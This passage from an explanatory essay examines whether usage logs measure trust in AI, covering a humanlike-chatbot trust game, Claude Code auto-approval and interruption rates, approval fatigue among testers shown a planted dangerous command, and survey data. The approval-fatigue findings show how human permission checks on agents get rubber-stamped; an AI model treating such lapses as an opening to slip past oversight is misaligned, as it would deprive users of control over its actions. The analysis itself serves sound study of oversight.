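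Stated trust and behaviour seemed to respond differently to the design in some countries. Humanlike design raised stated trust in Brazil. In Japan, the version with a humanlike appearance but little warmth lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues describe no matching changes in the points people sent. However, each country had only about 100 people per version, too few to detect small effects. Comparing three humanlike versions with the plain one in six countries on six outcomes also makes 108 comparisons, about five of which would be significant by chance. The researchers call the country results exploratory.

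Equal averages also can't show whether the people who reported more trust were the ones who sent more points. There are reasons to expect only a weak link. The researchers told participants that the chatbot was trying to maximise its own points. Since the game triples whatever a player sends, a player gains by sending points only if the chatbot returns more than a third of what it receives, and a chatbot that pursued that aim would return nothing. Someone could therefore believe everything it said about cooking and still sensibly keep all 100 points. The game mostly tests trust in the chatbot's generosity, while one of the three questions is about its accuracy. Letting people bet points on whether its next answer was correct would match that question better.

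Humanlike design made people send more messages, but neither the questions nor the game showed an overall change in trust. A company that used message counts as a proxy for trust would have concluded that trust had risen.

### Coding agents: more freedom and more interruptions

Outside experiments, companies often have only usage logs. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that conversation logs show what users say next but little about their private beliefs or later decisions. The same problem arises with AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions.

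Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic sells to programmers, is an agent that reads and edits files and runs commands. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of the agent, using data from late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users could approve all actions in advance, and could interrupt the agent while it was working. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts.

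| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% | About 9% |

Taken separately, the first row suggests that trust grows with experience and the second that it shrinks. Anthropic says the gradual rise in auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust". It attributes the increase in interruptions to a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

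The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the experienced users as not intervening much more often. The increase is only four percentage points per turn, but over a ten-turn session it would raise the chance of at least one interruption from 40 to 61 percent if turns were independent.

Simple arithmetic shows what the company's explanation would require. If experience changed only how often people used auto-approval, the rate of interruptions within each mode would stay the same. Let a be the percentage of turns that people interrupt in auto-approved sessions and m the percentage in the others, and assume that both kinds of session have the same number of turns:

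0.2a + 0.8m = 5

0.4a + 0.6m = 9

The solution is a = 21 and m = 1, so for the change of mode to explain the whole rise, people would have to interrupt about one turn in five with auto-approval and one in a hundred without it. Such a large gap is possible, because someone who approves each action can refuse the next one instead of interrupting. But if the real gap is smaller, something else must also have raised the rate. One possibility, which Anthropic mentions, is that experienced users have a better sense of when to step in.

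### Other explanations for the same logs

**Default settings.** Anthropic acknowledges that its default pushed new users towards approving each action. Some users may have wanted to give the agent more independence from the start but taken time to find the setting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on several plans use auto mode from August 14, 2026, unless the user has chosen otherwise. In this mode, a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks risky ones. The share of sessions without manual approval could therefore jump that month even if users' opinion of the agent did not change.

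**Approval fatigue.** Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39 percent of its plans. If approval measured trust, the first figure would suggest that users trust the agent almost completely, and the second that the same users trust it only moderately. The rates may differ because a request to run one command interrupts the work and is usually harmless, while a plan gives users something to think about and change.

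Anthropic also tested how carefully people read these requests. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, though part of this fall could be because fast clickers reach 50 requests more often. The testers also had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. Still, the low refusal rate suggests that approval often depends very little on the action. Anthropic published these figures to promote auto mode, but they weaken its earlier argument about trust, because a user who is tired of clicking may turn on auto-approval without trusting the agent any more than before.

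Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, and Anthropic found that people interrupt more on complex tasks. Longer turns would also give users more time to interrupt. If the chance of interrupting per minute stayed the same, turns just under twice as long would raise the share of turns interrupted from 5 to 9 percent.

Human involvement also varies with task difficulty. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a human was involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People's reluctance to approve hundreds of steps one at a time explains this drop better than greater trust in agents on complex tasks.

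The experienced group contains only people who kept using the product, so it excludes less satisfied users who left. Its members had also signed up after September 19, 2025, and the figures appeared on February 18, 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from the rest from the beginning.

Departures alone could produce the rise in auto-approval. If 70 cautious users auto-approve 10 percent of their sessions and 30 bold ones auto-approve 45 percent, the average is about 20 percent. If all the bold users stay but only four of the cautious ones do, the average rises to 41 percent, although nobody has changed their behaviour. That rate of departure would be extreme, so departures probably explain only part of the trend. They also don't easily explain the rise in interruptions, because if dissatisfied users interrupt more, their departure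 should lower the interruption rate.

New users can also distort what the logs show about trust. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic lists growing trust among the possible causes of the rise. It suggests that the decline may have come from a doubling of the number of users and a return from holiday projects to more limited work tasks. Such changes in users and tasks can also lengthen turns.

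### Why people interrupt

The reasons for interrupting also count against reading it simply as distrust. Anthropic had its Claude model sort 500,000 interruptions by cause.

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical information or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
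| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

The first category includes both correcting the agent's mistakes and adding details the programmer forgot. A programmer who corrects a mistake may trust the agent less afterwards, but one who adds a forgotten detail may blame only themselves. At least 12 percent of interruptions need not involve any fault in the agent, because the users had enough help or changed the requirements.

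Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have trusted the agent more by December, but they may also have had fewer mistakes to correct. The same problem arose with the patrol drone, because people took over when it drifted off course, regardless of their general opinion of it.

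Anthropic's explanation is plausible, and the company could test it with its logs. Because it can link sessions from the same user, it could follow individuals from their first session, so that users who leave don't distort the comparison. It could compare interruptions with and without auto-approval on tasks of similar difficulty, counting them per minute as well as per turn. To test for fatigue, it could check whether people tend to turn on auto-approval just after a session with many approval requests. These tests would not measure trust directly, but they would rule out several of the other explanations.

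### Rising use and falling trust

Inferring trust from adoption can give the wrong direction of change, because use of a tool and distrust of it can rise together. Surveys can measure trust directly. In the 2025 Developer Survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84 percent of respondents used AI tools or planned to, up from 76 percent a year earlier. Over the same period, the share who distrusted the accuracy of those tools rose from 31 to 46 percent. Only 33 percent said they trusted it.

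Several things could produce this pattern. People who were sceptical of AI may have started using it because their employers or colleagues did. Regular users may also have seen more mistakes. The two questions also cover different things, since someone can plan to use a tool for simple jobs and still distrust its answers to hard ones.

Programmers can also benefit from a tool they expect to fail. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. An agent's attempt takes 15 minutes to request and check, and if the code doesn't work, the programmer throws it away and does the whole task by hand. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the expected time in minutes is

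15 + (1 − p) × 60

This is less than an hour whenever p is above 25 percent. A programmer who expects 60 percent of attempts to succeed would expect to spend 39 minutes on average. A programmer who expects 30 percent to succeed and one who expects 95 percent would both use the agent every time, so their usage would look the same.

The calculation assumes that checking is quick and catches every mistake. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test, but checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. If checking took 50 minutes instead of 15, the agent would have to succeed more than 83 percent of the time to be worth using. Choosing to use the agent would then be stronger evidence of trust, at least among people who check its work.

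The amount of use has the same weakness as a measure of trust. In a later report based on about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic says that people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Those people could be confidently handing over their work or spending much of the week correcting the tool's code. Comparing the figure with the Stack Overflow survey can't show which, because the survey also includes people who use other tools or none. A company could learn more by asking a random sample of its users how likely they think a piece of code is to work, just before they review it, and then recording how carefully they check it.
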